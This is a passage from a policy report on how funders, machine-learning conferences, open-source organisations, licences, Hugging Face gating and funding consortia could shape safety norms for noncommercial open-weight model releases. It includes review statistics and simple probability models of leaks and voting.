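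The unilateralist's curse applies to funders as well as developers, because a developer needs only one funder that sets no safety condition. Funders could reduce this problem by agreeing on a common safety condition, but most would have to accept that safety should sometimes come before openness.

Developers find it harder to replace a funder as models get more expensive. Many foundations could pay for a training run like Olmo 3's, but few could pay for one of 10^26 operations. A handful of donors could therefore set conditions for the largest noncommercial models. Those conditions would not cover cheaper models like K2 Horizon, whose main funder is a government that wants to publish it.

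Funders can also use conditions for purposes other than safety. In 2025, NSF cancelled more than a thousand grants that did not fit the Trump administration's priorities. That gives researchers good reason to distrust a broad power to withhold money over a model's "risks". A condition that names the test, the threshold and an independent tester before training starts would be harder to misuse, and would let developers decide whether to accept the money on those terms.

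## Studies of ethics review at machine learning conferences

Academic researchers build their careers on papers, and the most prestigious machine learning papers appear at conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The organisers could in principle refuse papers about carelessly released models. All three conferences have ethics rules but rarely reject a paper for breaking them. After a rejection or withdrawal, authors seldom change the part of their research that drew an ethics complaint. Developers often publish a model's weights before any reviewer reads the paper.

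### From impact statements to a checklist

In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring every paper to discuss its possible good and bad effects on society. Reviewers judged technical merit but could flag a paper for ethical concerns. A flagged paper then needed approval from a second group with expertise in ethics, according to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020). *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* reports that thirteen papers with strong technical reviews went to this group. The organisers rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic datasets.

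Those rejections seem to conflict with *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022), which reports that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds that year. The organisers may have found other faults in the four papers.

NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section in 2021 with a checklist, which also covers reproducibility and transparency. Authors answer each question and add a short justification. In *ARA* (2026), a paper about automated checks of reproducibility, the ethics justification is a single routine sentence saying that the authors reviewed and followed the code of ethics. The answer on societal impact is more thoughtful and useful, and considers how such tools could affect peer review.

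### What authors wrote

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the 2020 statements from all accepted papers and compared them by the authors' location, type of employer and subject. They also measured how far authors engaged with the task and whether they discussed harms as well as benefits. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a sample of the statements closely and grouped the recurring themes. Authors wrote about bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, with varying detail and certainty, and some recommended ways to reduce harm.

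Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues examined 231 statements from 2021, along with the public ethics reviews. They focused on whether authors thought they could prevent harm themselves or left it to someone else. This question matters for open models because their developers can't control users after release.

These studies are good evidence of what researchers considered worth mentioning, but they can't show whether writing a statement changed anyone's plans, since most authors write one after finishing the research.

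### The present rules

At NeurIPS, a reviewer or an area chair (a senior researcher who oversees the reviews of a group of papers) can flag a paper under headings such as privacy or "safety and security". Ethics reviewers then judge whether the concern is valid and suggest ways to reduce the risk, and the authors can reply. The ordinary reviewers and area chair take the ethics reviews and any reply into account. According to the main-track handbook from NeurIPS (2026), ethics reviewers can't reject a paper, but the program chairs, who run the selection, can in extreme cases.

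*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that some ethics reviewers went beyond asking for extra discussion and recommended new experiments, a different dataset or limits on distributing data and code. However, NeurIPS instructs its ethics reviewers that a paper doesn't need to resolve a risk completely.

NeurIPS also has a code of ethics, which Bengio, Luccioni and Raji linked to "more purposeful dissemination" of models and datasets in *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*. Under the code, researchers should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards that allow "controlled use", such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct before getting access. Taken seriously, this would rule out unrestricted downloads of a dangerous model. But the code also encourages authors to share weights and settings so that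 outsiders can examine their work, and it doesn't specify which tests would show that a model is high-risk, so Ai2 could cite it in favour of publishing almost any model.

| | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What authors write about ethics | Compulsory checklist | Impact statement | Optional ethics statement |
| Main standard | Code of ethics, with safeguards for high-risk models | Discuss risks directly tied to the work | Code of general principles |
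| Who can flag a paper | Reviewers and area chairs | Reviewers | Reviewers |
| Posting the paper online before a decision | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

ICML has the weakest rule for general-purpose models. Its *Research Ethics* says that authors need not deal comprehensively with risks from general-purpose methods "being applied in unforeseeable or speculative ways". Language models are highly general-purpose, so a developer could argue that the risk of its model helping with biological weapons is speculative, and could argue this more easily if it had never tested for that risk. ICML also tells authors that the changes reviewers suggest to accepted papers are optional.

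ICML's 2026 review form, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), makes the ethics flag optional. The form has no category for dangerous capabilities; the closest is "inappropriate potential applications". ICLR requires authors to acknowledge a code of ethics, but describes the code as a set of principles and not as prescriptive. ICLR now requires a statement about the use of AI tools in writing a paper, but only recommends an ethics statement.

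### How often review affects a paper

NeurIPS has published the most figures. The table's data come from Bengio and colleagues, a NeurIPS report (2023) and a NeurIPS fact sheet (2024).

| Year | Papers submitted | Papers flagged | Share flagged | Reported outcomes on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% | 1 rejected, 8 accepted on conditions |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | 4.4% | 4 dataset papers recommended for rejection or conditions |
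| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% | Not given |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | 5.5% | Not given |

The 2021 row excludes the separate datasets track, where the organisers rejected one more paper partly over ethics. The 2022 outcomes come from *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022), which gives a slightly higher count of flagged papers, 500. In 2021, ethics review led to a rejection or a condition for about one main-track paper in a thousand. NeurIPS intends such outcomes to be rare. In its latest call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says that the process isn't punitive, and that it invited authors whose papers were rejected for gross violations to revise and resubmit them.

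Results at other conferences were similar. In 2023, ICLR screened 190 flagged papers, discussed at least 20 in detail and accepted five conditionally. At the 2024 meeting of ACL, the main conference on language processing, reviewers flagged 391 papers, of which 75 needed a full ethics review. The ethics committee recommended rejecting four, according to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024).

The workload is growing quickly. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025, up from 9,467 in 2020, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025). A NeurIPS fact sheet (2025) puts the number of ethics reviewers that year at 641, up from 377 in 2024. At ICLR, the number of flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026.

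Most ethics flags concern data and fairness. At NeurIPS in 2023, reviewers raised bias and discrimination in 122 of the 395 flagged main-track papers, privacy and security in 91, and inappropriate applications in 76. CSPaper's *ICLR 2025 Townhall* (2025), a forum account of a meeting with the organisers, reports that the legality of data was the largest concern at ICLR in 2025 and that AI models had written some of the ethics reviews.

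Whether a paper gets flagged also depends heavily on who reads it. In 2021 NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. If one committee flagged a paper, the other therefore had only about a 13% chance of doing so. That is better than chance, but far too unreliable for deciding who may release a dangerous model. The ethics reviewers disagreed as well. At least one of the two saw no ethical issue in 61% of the papers they both assessed, and in 42% of those cases the other did see one:

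0.61 × 0.42 ≈ 26%

They were therefore split on about a quarter of such papers. Many reviewers also flag papers without giving a reason. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* now list common mistakes to reduce false flags.

### Whether authors change their research

The best evidence on what happens after a paper is flagged on ethics grounds comes from *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* by Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026). They chose ICLR because it publishes every submission and its reviews, even for rejected papers. Among 47,893 submissions, they found 2,498 with ethics flags, of which 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. They searched for later public versions of those papers, checked likely matches by hand and confirmed 446. They then compared each later version with the original submission to see whether its authors had changed the part the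 reviewer objected to.

| Change in the later version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No visible change related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly different wording or more discussion | 153 | 34% |
| Changed methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

In some of the 76 papers with real changes, authors added safety tests, removed personal identifiers, or changed who could access their data. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Three of the 25 researchers invited to an interview agreed. One said reviews were "mostly to filter out papers", and another described rewriting the introduction and abstract while leaving the methods almost unchanged.

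The figure of 17% probably understates how authors respond to justified complaints. In 2021, both ethics reviewers saw no issue in about 35% of the NeurIPS papers they assessed. If the same share of the ICLR flags was mistaken, and none of those authors changed anything, the share of justified flags followed by a real change would be:

76 / (446 × 0.65) ≈ 26%

The study also leaves out accepted papers, over which the organisers have the most leverage. All eight papers that NeurIPS accepted on ethical conditions in 2021 eventually met them. The study could also overstate the flag's effect, since some of the 76 authors may have changed their work for other reasons. The results suggest that authors will meet a specific demand when acceptance depends on it, but often ignore the same advice once they can take the paper elsewhere.

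Researchers whose paper is flagged for ethics concerns can easily submit it elsewhere. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to look for a paper's earlier reviews, because these could reveal who wrote it. Nishi and colleagues therefore propose that authors confidentially disclose past ethics flags when they resubmit, so that an independent ethics reviewer can check whether the concern still applies.

### Weights go online before review

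Even reliable reviewers would usually see an open model too late to affect its release. Ai2 released its first OLMo model in February 2024 and presented the paper at ACL that August. MBZUAI published K2 Horizon's weights on 3 September 2026. If MBZUAI had submitted a paper on the model to ICLR by the 16 September deadline, it would have received a decision on 9 December, 97 days after the release.

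Recipes can also become public before the conference. OpenAI posted the GPT-3 paper online in May 2020, more than six months before NeurIPS gave it a best paper award that December. The paper included a broader impact section, as NeurIPS required. ICLR would be an especially poor place to send a dangerous recipe, because it makes all submissions public, even those it rejects.

Developers can also release influential papers without going through a conference, as OpenAI did with its GPT-2 paper and Meta did with its first LLaMA paper.

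Reviewers assess a paper rather than the model it describes. NeurIPS limits supplementary code and data to 100 megabytes, while the weights of Olmo 3 32B are about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Authors could link to the weights, but NeurIPS asked each ethics reviewer this year to handle up to five papers during a two-week main review period. A volunteer with that workload can check whether the authors report a test for biological misuse, but is very unlikely to run one.

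Review has sometimes affected what authors distribute. The conditions NeurIPS set in 2020 included removing datasets, ethics reviewers in 2021 recommended restrictions on sharing data and code, and some authors in Nishi and colleagues' study changed their release plans. None of these accounts identifies a language model whose weights a developer withheld or delayed because of a review.

A review can miss serious problems in a dataset, as happened with LAION-5B, a set of links to nearly six billion captioned images. LAION, a German nonprofit, released it in March 2022, and the paper won an award at NeurIPS that year. LAION took the dataset offline in December 2023, after Stanford researchers examined it and found links to images of child sexual abuse. It released a cleaned version in August 2024.

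A conference could still influence releases that happen before review if developers know its rules in advance. In 2005, for example, leading medical journals began refusing to publish new clinical trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients. Registrations in the main US database rose by 73% between May and October that year. AI conferences could similarly refuse any paper about a new model whose developer had not published specified safety tests before releasing the weights. Reviewers could check this by comparing two dates, without having to judge how dangerous the model was.

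Such a rule would probably influence Ai2 and the Swiss universities, whose researchers want to publish at these conferences. MBZUAI is also a university, but its government funder might care more about launching a model promptly than about publishing a paper. If only one conference adopted the rule, the main effect would be that researchers submit their papers elsewhere, so at least the three largest would need to adopt it together.

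So far, conferences have used their influence over releases mainly to encourage openness. In 2025 NeurIPS tightened its requirements for submitting, hosting and reproducing datasets, partly to make them easier to access, according to its *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025).

### Changing habits or producing routine text

Defenders of ethics review don't expect it to stop many papers. Bengio and colleagues called it "educational, not prohibitive", and hoped it would prompt authors to reflect. On this view, a researcher who has to think about misuse for every paper will eventually do so at the beginning of a project. Luccioni and colleagues say Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford cited the NeurIPS process as a reason for starting their own internal reviews. If so, conferences have had some influence before publication, although this account comes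 from the people who ran the process.

The NeurIPS ethics chairs were also encouraged that the share of dataset papers reviewers flagged fell from 25% in 2022 to 11% in 2023. This is weak evidence, because the number of flags depends on the reviewers as much as on the authors. The overall share of flagged papers rose again the next year.

The opposing view is that authors learn to write whatever gets a paper through review. ICML has made this easy by including in its paper template a ready-made impact statement, which says that the work has many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Nishi and colleagues' results also favour this view, but they followed individual papers, usually for a short time. They could therefore have missed researchers who ignored a complaint about a finished project but planned the next one differently.

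Release decisions would be better evidence than more analysis of statements. If review changes habits, researchers who have been through it should test their models more thoroughly and restrict the risky ones more often, even when they never submit a paper about them. If it produces only routine text, only their papers will change. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its review process. It could offer ethics advice to a random selection of research groups at the start of their projects, and compare their releases with those of other groups a year or two later. Such a trial could reveal a good deal about ordinary researchers, but there are too few noncommercial developers of large models for it to reveal much about them.

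## Open-source AI organisations as places to agree on release norms

Open developers already meet in several organisations that write definitions, licences and tests for AI models. Most of that work defines or promotes openness. One of them, Partnership on AI, has advised developers to restrict access to the most capable models at first, but the advice is voluntary. Open developers can agree quickly when they want to, as they did in July 2026, when EleutherAI, Open Athena, Nous Research and Hugging Face joined more than 200 other organisations in asking the US government not to restrict open weights.

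### What five organisations produce

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 with more than 50 members, including EPFL, ETH Zurich and MBZUAI. The universities behind Apertus and K2 Horizon therefore already share a forum. The AI Alliance has lobbied against New York's original RAISE bill and started Project Tapestry, a joint effort to build a foundation for "open and sovereign AI".

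The Linux Foundation hosts Linux and many other shared software projects. Its Model Openness Framework sorts releases into three classes. The lowest requires the weights and some documents, including evaluation results. The middle class adds code, and the highest adds training data and intermediate checkpoints. The foundation also wrote OpenMDW, which Lambert describes as a permissive licence covering weights, data and code together. NVIDIA uses the licence for Nemotron 3.

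The Open Source Initiative (OSI) published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires that people be able to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and that the developer supply the weights, the code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build an equivalent system.

Partnership on AI, which several large technology companies founded in 2016, is the only one of the five to have recommended limits on release. Ai2 joined it in 2017. Under its October 2023 guidance, a developer selects its model's capability level and planned type of release, and gets a matching list of safety practices. The partnership advises developers of frontier models to start with staged release and restricted access, and to consider open release only once they are confident that they can manage the risks. Most noncommercial models trail the frontier, so they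 would fall outside that advice, as they fall outside the Seoul commitments.

The engineering consortium MLCommons writes tests, including AILuminate, a benchmark that checks how chatbots respond to thousands of prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as weapons that can cause mass casualties. In December 2024, a version of Ai2's OLMo received the lowest grade, "Poor". MLCommons' president pointed out that OLMo was a research model not designed with safety in mind. The grade had no consequence for the release because MLCommons sets no minimum grade.

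| Organisation | Who belongs | Who decides | Effect on releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alliance | Companies, universities, nonprofits | A governing board; members run the working groups | No limits |
| Linux Foundation | Mostly companies | A board on which top-paying companies hold most seats | No limits; fuller releases get a higher class |
| OSI | Individuals and open-source groups, with corporate sponsors | A board, most of whose members the membership votes on | No limits; rejects restrictions on use |
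| Partnership on AI | Companies, nonprofits, academics | A board with corporate and nonprofit members | Advises caution with frontier models |
| MLCommons | Companies and academics | A board; members write the tests | Measures safety but sets no pass mark |

None of these organisations can order a member to withhold a model, but they can influence what other developers consider good practice. For now, the most respected practice is to publish everything. Under the Model Openness Framework, a nonprofit that withheld the data behind one dangerous ability could drop from the highest class to a lower one, even if it published everything else.

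Small changes could make these standards more useful for safety. The framework's lowest class already requires evaluation results, so the Linux Foundation could specify that these include a test of whether the model can help someone make biological weapons. MBZUAI would then have had to run the test it left out for K2 Horizon, or accept that the model didn't qualify. A developer could still publish a model that did badly, but it would be harder to release one without knowing what it could do.

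### Why OSI rejects limits on use

OSI's objection to restrictions is much older than its AI definition. One of the ten conditions in OSI's standard for open-source software, as listed by Mozilla, is that a licence must not discriminate against any field of endeavour. This rule prevents developers from excluding either business use or weapons research.

OSI tested its AI definition on existing models before adopting it. EleutherAI's Pythia and Ai2's OLMo passed. BLOOM and TII's Falcon did not, though OSI thought they probably would if their developers changed the legal terms. BLOOM's terms banned a list of harmful uses. This ban was the volunteers' main attempt at restraint, and it kept their model from counting as open source.

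OSI's definition is still compatible with an agreement to withhold dangerous models, because it only covers what a developer must provide to call a model open source. A developer can withhold a model, delay its release for testing, or filter its training data without breaking the definition's rules. Releasing a model with conditions does conflict with the definition.

### The July 2026 letter

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter to American policymakers dated 24 July 2026, is the best recent evidence of what open developers will do together. It had 25 signatories at launch, not including OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*. By 3 August, Microsoft listed more than 270, including OpenAI and Google.

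EleutherAI and Open Athena were on that list, along with Nous Research, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. The other four organisations in the table were not, and neither was any university. Ai2 was also absent, although it argues in *Who gets to understand AI* that universities and nonprofits need continued access to open models, data and methods.

The signatories accept that modified versions of released weights are hard to trace, but argue that prohibition is the wrong response. They say that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They want safeguards "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for a product that a company can withdraw, but poor for released weights, because the developer can't recall them after the harm is demonstrated.

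The letter's signatories ask policymakers to fund computing power for researchers, along with shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks. They don't promise to test a model or hold one back. The evaluation frameworks could help an agreement, since a nonprofit that can't afford tests for dangerous capabilities could use government-funded ones.

At least nine of the twenty Seoul signatories also signed the letter: Amazon, Cohere, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Nvidia and OpenAI. The two positions are compatible, because a company can oppose a ban and still withhold its own most dangerous models. EleutherAI and Open Athena have signed only the letter, which shows that they are willing to act jointly to protect open release, but not that they would refuse to discuss limits they had helped design. Signing a letter is also a much smaller commitment than giving up a release.

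*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes two other statements from the same week. Anthropic, which did not sign Microsoft's letter, said it had never advocated a ban on open weights, but called for action against companies that train models on its outputs without permission. In the other statement, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The employees signed as individuals, so they could support restraint without their employers' agreement. Researchers at noncommercial developers could do the same.

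Mozilla reported in September that the US government had debated a ban and decided against it. The open-weights letter may have influenced that decision, but officials had other reasons to hesitate, including competition with China, so it is hard to know how much difference the signatories made.

### Licences that restrict use

A developer can try to control a model after release through its licence, which lets people use the model on certain conditions. The developer can sue anyone who breaks those conditions, without involving a regulator. BLOOM's 2022 licence has 13 restrictions. For example, users may not exploit children or use the model to give medical advice. Anyone who shares a modified version must pass on the same restrictions. Weapons are not on the list, although the ban on breaking the law would cover many uses of them.

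Licences that restrict how people can use software or models spread quickly, and around 40,000 repositories had adopted them by the end of 2023. This figure doesn't measure how many users obeyed the restrictions.

The evidence on compliance is discouraging. In 2025, researchers traced licences from 1.6 million models on Hugging Face into about 140,000 software projects on GitHub. In 35.5% of the cases where an application used a model, its developers had dropped restrictive terms by releasing the work under a permissive licence. Many of them probably misunderstood the terms, and dropping a clause doesn't mean that anyone misused the model. Still, restrictions can do little to limit later users if they aren't passed on. Lambert says that another kind of condition, which requires companies to display a model's name in their products, has largely "never stuck".

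Enforcement would be difficult even against a user who knew the rules. The developer would have to find out what the user was doing on a private computer and then get a court to uphold the licence. Lambert notes that much of this area is untested, and it isn't settled whether copyright protects model weights, which a computer produces through training. The risk of breaching a contract is also unlikely to deter a criminal planning an attack.

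Ai2 tried a stricter approach and gave it up. In August 2023 it released Dolma, the training dataset for its first OLMo model, under its own ImpACT licence. Users had to give their contact details, state what they planned to do with the data, and tell Ai2 about anything they made from it. They also had to agree not to use it for purposes such as military surveillance or disinformation. In April 2024 Ai2 switched to a standard data licence that mainly requires users to give credit.

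Google also moved to a standard open-source licence with Gemma 4, after restricting how people could use the first three generations of Gemma models and reserving a right to limit their use remotely. Other companies have kept conditions. According to Lambert, Meta's Muse and MiniMax M3 have acceptable-use policies, and companies above a $10 billion threshold need a security review to use GLM-5.3. These conditions may influence large companies with lawyers and reputations to protect, but they are much less useful against the small groups and individuals that biological safeguards are meant to stop.

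### Gated access on Hugging Face

Hugging Face lets developers require people to log in, share their contact details and accept the developer's terms before downloading a model. The developer can approve all requests automatically or review each one by hand. Manual review restricts who can download the weights, but it protects them only as long as every approved user keeps them private.

Meta's first LLaMA model is the clearest case of failure. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied through its own form, and someone posted them publicly about a week later. Lambert's October 2026 lecture still links to a copy of the model on Hugging Face under an account that isn't Meta's.

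Gating can also fail without a leak. Meta required people to fill in a form before downloading Llama 2 and Llama 3, but the models' licences allowed redistribution of the weights. Nous Research uploaded copies that anyone could download without the form. Gating therefore works only if the licence forbids redistribution and users comply with it.

The number of users matters a great deal. Suppose each approved user has a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is:

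1 − 0.995^n

This is about 10% with 20 approved testers and about 92% with 500 approved researchers. The 0.5% is invented, but the example illustrates why gating suits short-term testing by a few trusted people better than a permanent research release.

Hugging Face itself may be the more promising place to set a release rule. Ai2, Marin, MBZUAI and the Apertus team all publish models there, and the company has occasionally intervened. In June 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a version of EleutherAI's GPT-J that a YouTuber had trained on posts from an extremist message board. People who had already downloaded the model could still share it, so the decision only limited its spread.

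Hugging Face could require developers of large new models to publish specified safety tests before their weights go live. A determined developer could upload the model elsewhere, but a nonprofit that wants people to find and use its work would have a good reason to comply. Hugging Face would lose some business to other hosts. It might also worry about creating the sort of barrier it had asked the government to avoid when it signed the July letter. A testing rule would be easier to reconcile with the letter than a ban, because the developer would still decide whether to publish.

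### A consortium to pay for open models

Rising costs could bring open developers together, which shared principles haven't done. In *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, published on Interconnects, Nathan Lambert argues that no single organisation will keep paying for open models close to the frontier, because companies can earn more by keeping their best models closed and the cost of training is rising from millions of dollars to billions. He reached this view after talking to Percy Liang, who leads Marin. Lambert expects that a group of companies will eventually pay for a shared set of open models, with each contributing perhaps a tenth or a fiftieth of the cost.

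In return, members could influence choices such as the models' sizes, or get early access to build tools for them. If a model cost $1 billion, each of 50 members would pay $20 million. That is about three times the estimated cost of K2 Horizon's main training run, so members could still train weaker models on their own, and the consortium would control only the expensive ones.

For those models, it could greatly reduce the unilateralist's curse. The table shows the chance that a harmful model gets released when ten members might each misjudge it as safe. With a vote, at least six members have to approve the release.

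| How ten members decide | Each wrong 10% of the time | Each wrong 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, and anyone can release | 65% | 97% |
| Independently, by majority vote | 0.01% | 4.7% |
| All judging alike | 10% | 30% |

Voting greatly improves decisions when members judge independently, but if they all think alike, it works no better than one careful decision. Members of this consortium would share a strong interest, because all of them would have paid for a model they expected to use. The consortium would therefore be wise to give an outside tester a veto, or to let a minority of members delay a release.

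Giving members early access would suit safety testing well, because a tester could examine the finished model before its public release. But if all 50 members received the weights early, and each had an independent 0.5% chance of leaking them, the chance of a leak would be about 22%. Members could instead test the model on the consortium's own servers.

Lambert's proposal covers funding but not safety thresholds or rules for withholding a model. Lambert also expects consortia to fail by default, because training a good model requires a team to focus on one vision instead of pleasing every member. A commenter added that earlier attempts had failed because of problems with governance and sharing intellectual property.

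Research groups have cooperated more loosely. The SCI Institute, a computing centre at the University of Utah, describes the Trillion Parameter Consortium as a community of teams building very large models for science. Ai2 was a founding partner. Members collaborate on training methods, scientific data and ways to evaluate reliability, but they haven't pooled control over who may release a model, which would be the difficult part of any agreement.

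### Nvidia's coalition and Trillium Labs

Lambert sees Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition as an attempt to start a consortium with one rich company's money. NVIDIA (2026) announced it on 16 March with eight members, including Mistral, Perplexity and the American open-model company Reflection AI. The members will share expertise, data and computing power to develop an open model on Nvidia's cloud.

All eight are companies, so the coalition does not currently include any noncommercial developer. Only Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments, and METR had not found a safety framework from it. Nvidia does have a framework, and could apply it to the coalition's model because the model is trained on its computers. But Nvidia promised an open model before anyone knew what it would be able to do. Nvidia could easily have said in the announcement that it would publish the weights only if the model passed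 certain tests, but adding that condition now is harder.

Control by one company would make such a condition easy to enforce but would also make the coalition fragile. Lambert warned in April that Nvidia could pull back if its open models competed too successfully with its biggest customers, or if those customers built their own chips. Nvidia might also keep its best model for itself. Developers that had relied on the coalition would then go back to deciding separately.

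Trillium Labs, the nonprofit that Lambert runs, could be a more neutral convenor. On leaving Ai2, Lambert wrote in Interconnects about wanting to make the open ecosystem "better coordinated". Lambert also knows the head of Marin and has readers across the industry. But Trillium is very new. In May 2026, before its launch, its Hugging Face page listed one team member and no public models. It has no members that it could hold to an agreement, and no funding that it could withhold from them.

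Open developers would be more likely to trust Lambert in that role than a regulator, because Lambert is a colleague who has defended them. However, Lambert's media company signed the July letter, and Lambert discloses in Interconnects a paid advisory role at Arcee AI, an open-model company that also signed. An agreement to withhold models would therefore need someone else to judge whether a particular model met the agreed threshold.

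### Whether open developers would accept restraint from their peers

Open-source AI organisations could give release norms legitimacy, because developers who distrust governments and large AI companies might follow a rule written by people who share their reasons for publishing. Open-source programmers already accept short periods of secrecy. For example, the security teams of the main Linux distributions can keep a privately reported serious flaw confidential for up to 14 days while they prepare a fix. This restriction is small, but the community set it for itself, and most people involved consider it responsible rather than a betrayal of openness.

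The comparison has limits. A security team that keeps a flaw secret expects to publish the details soon, once a repair has made that safer. A model that helps someone make a pathogen may have no such repair, so a delay in releasing it could become indefinite. Requiring testing and a fixed waiting period would be closer to what open-source programmers already do.

The opposing view is that these organisations exist to promote openness and depend on companies that profit from it. Lambert's lecture lists reasons people support open models. Some want scientific progress or fear concentrated power, and others believe nobody should control such an important technology. Investors want to protect companies that build on open models, and big companies want the products that complement theirs to be cheap. A cloud company, for instance, sells more computing power when good models are free. *Open models,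 narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) goes further, arguing that self-interest on all sides has taken over the debate and hidden its real difficulties.

Organisations with corporate funding could still agree to restraint. Many of their funders promised in Seoul to hold back their own dangerous models and would lose an advantage if an outsider released an equivalent, so they could support a common rule for commercial reasons. But that would confirm some nonprofits' suspicion that safety rules protect the leading companies, which is a good reason to give nonprofits and outside scientists most of the votes.

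Open developers may also be more willing to discuss capability thresholds than their public letter suggests. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, quotes an account of a June meeting about the White House framework, at which a Reflection AI representative asked for capability-based exemptions for open models. Such an exemption implies a capability level above which it would no longer apply. Lambert also calls for a coalition to lobby for open models and work on their "safe rollout", and admits that the most capable ones pose a hard policy question.

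Lambert also thinks that only a global agreement could cap what open models can do, and that the world isn't close to one. If the American organisations agreed to wait while Chinese developers kept publishing, people could download a Chinese model instead. This is a strong objection to asking open developers to withhold models on their own, but only a weak objection to common tests, which each developer could still use to check a model before releasing it. Partnership on AI and MLCommons are the most natural places to write these tests, because Partnership on AI already gives advice on release and MLCommons already runs safety tests. OSI would have to change its basic purpose to do the same, whereas the Linux Foundation could add the tests to its framework.
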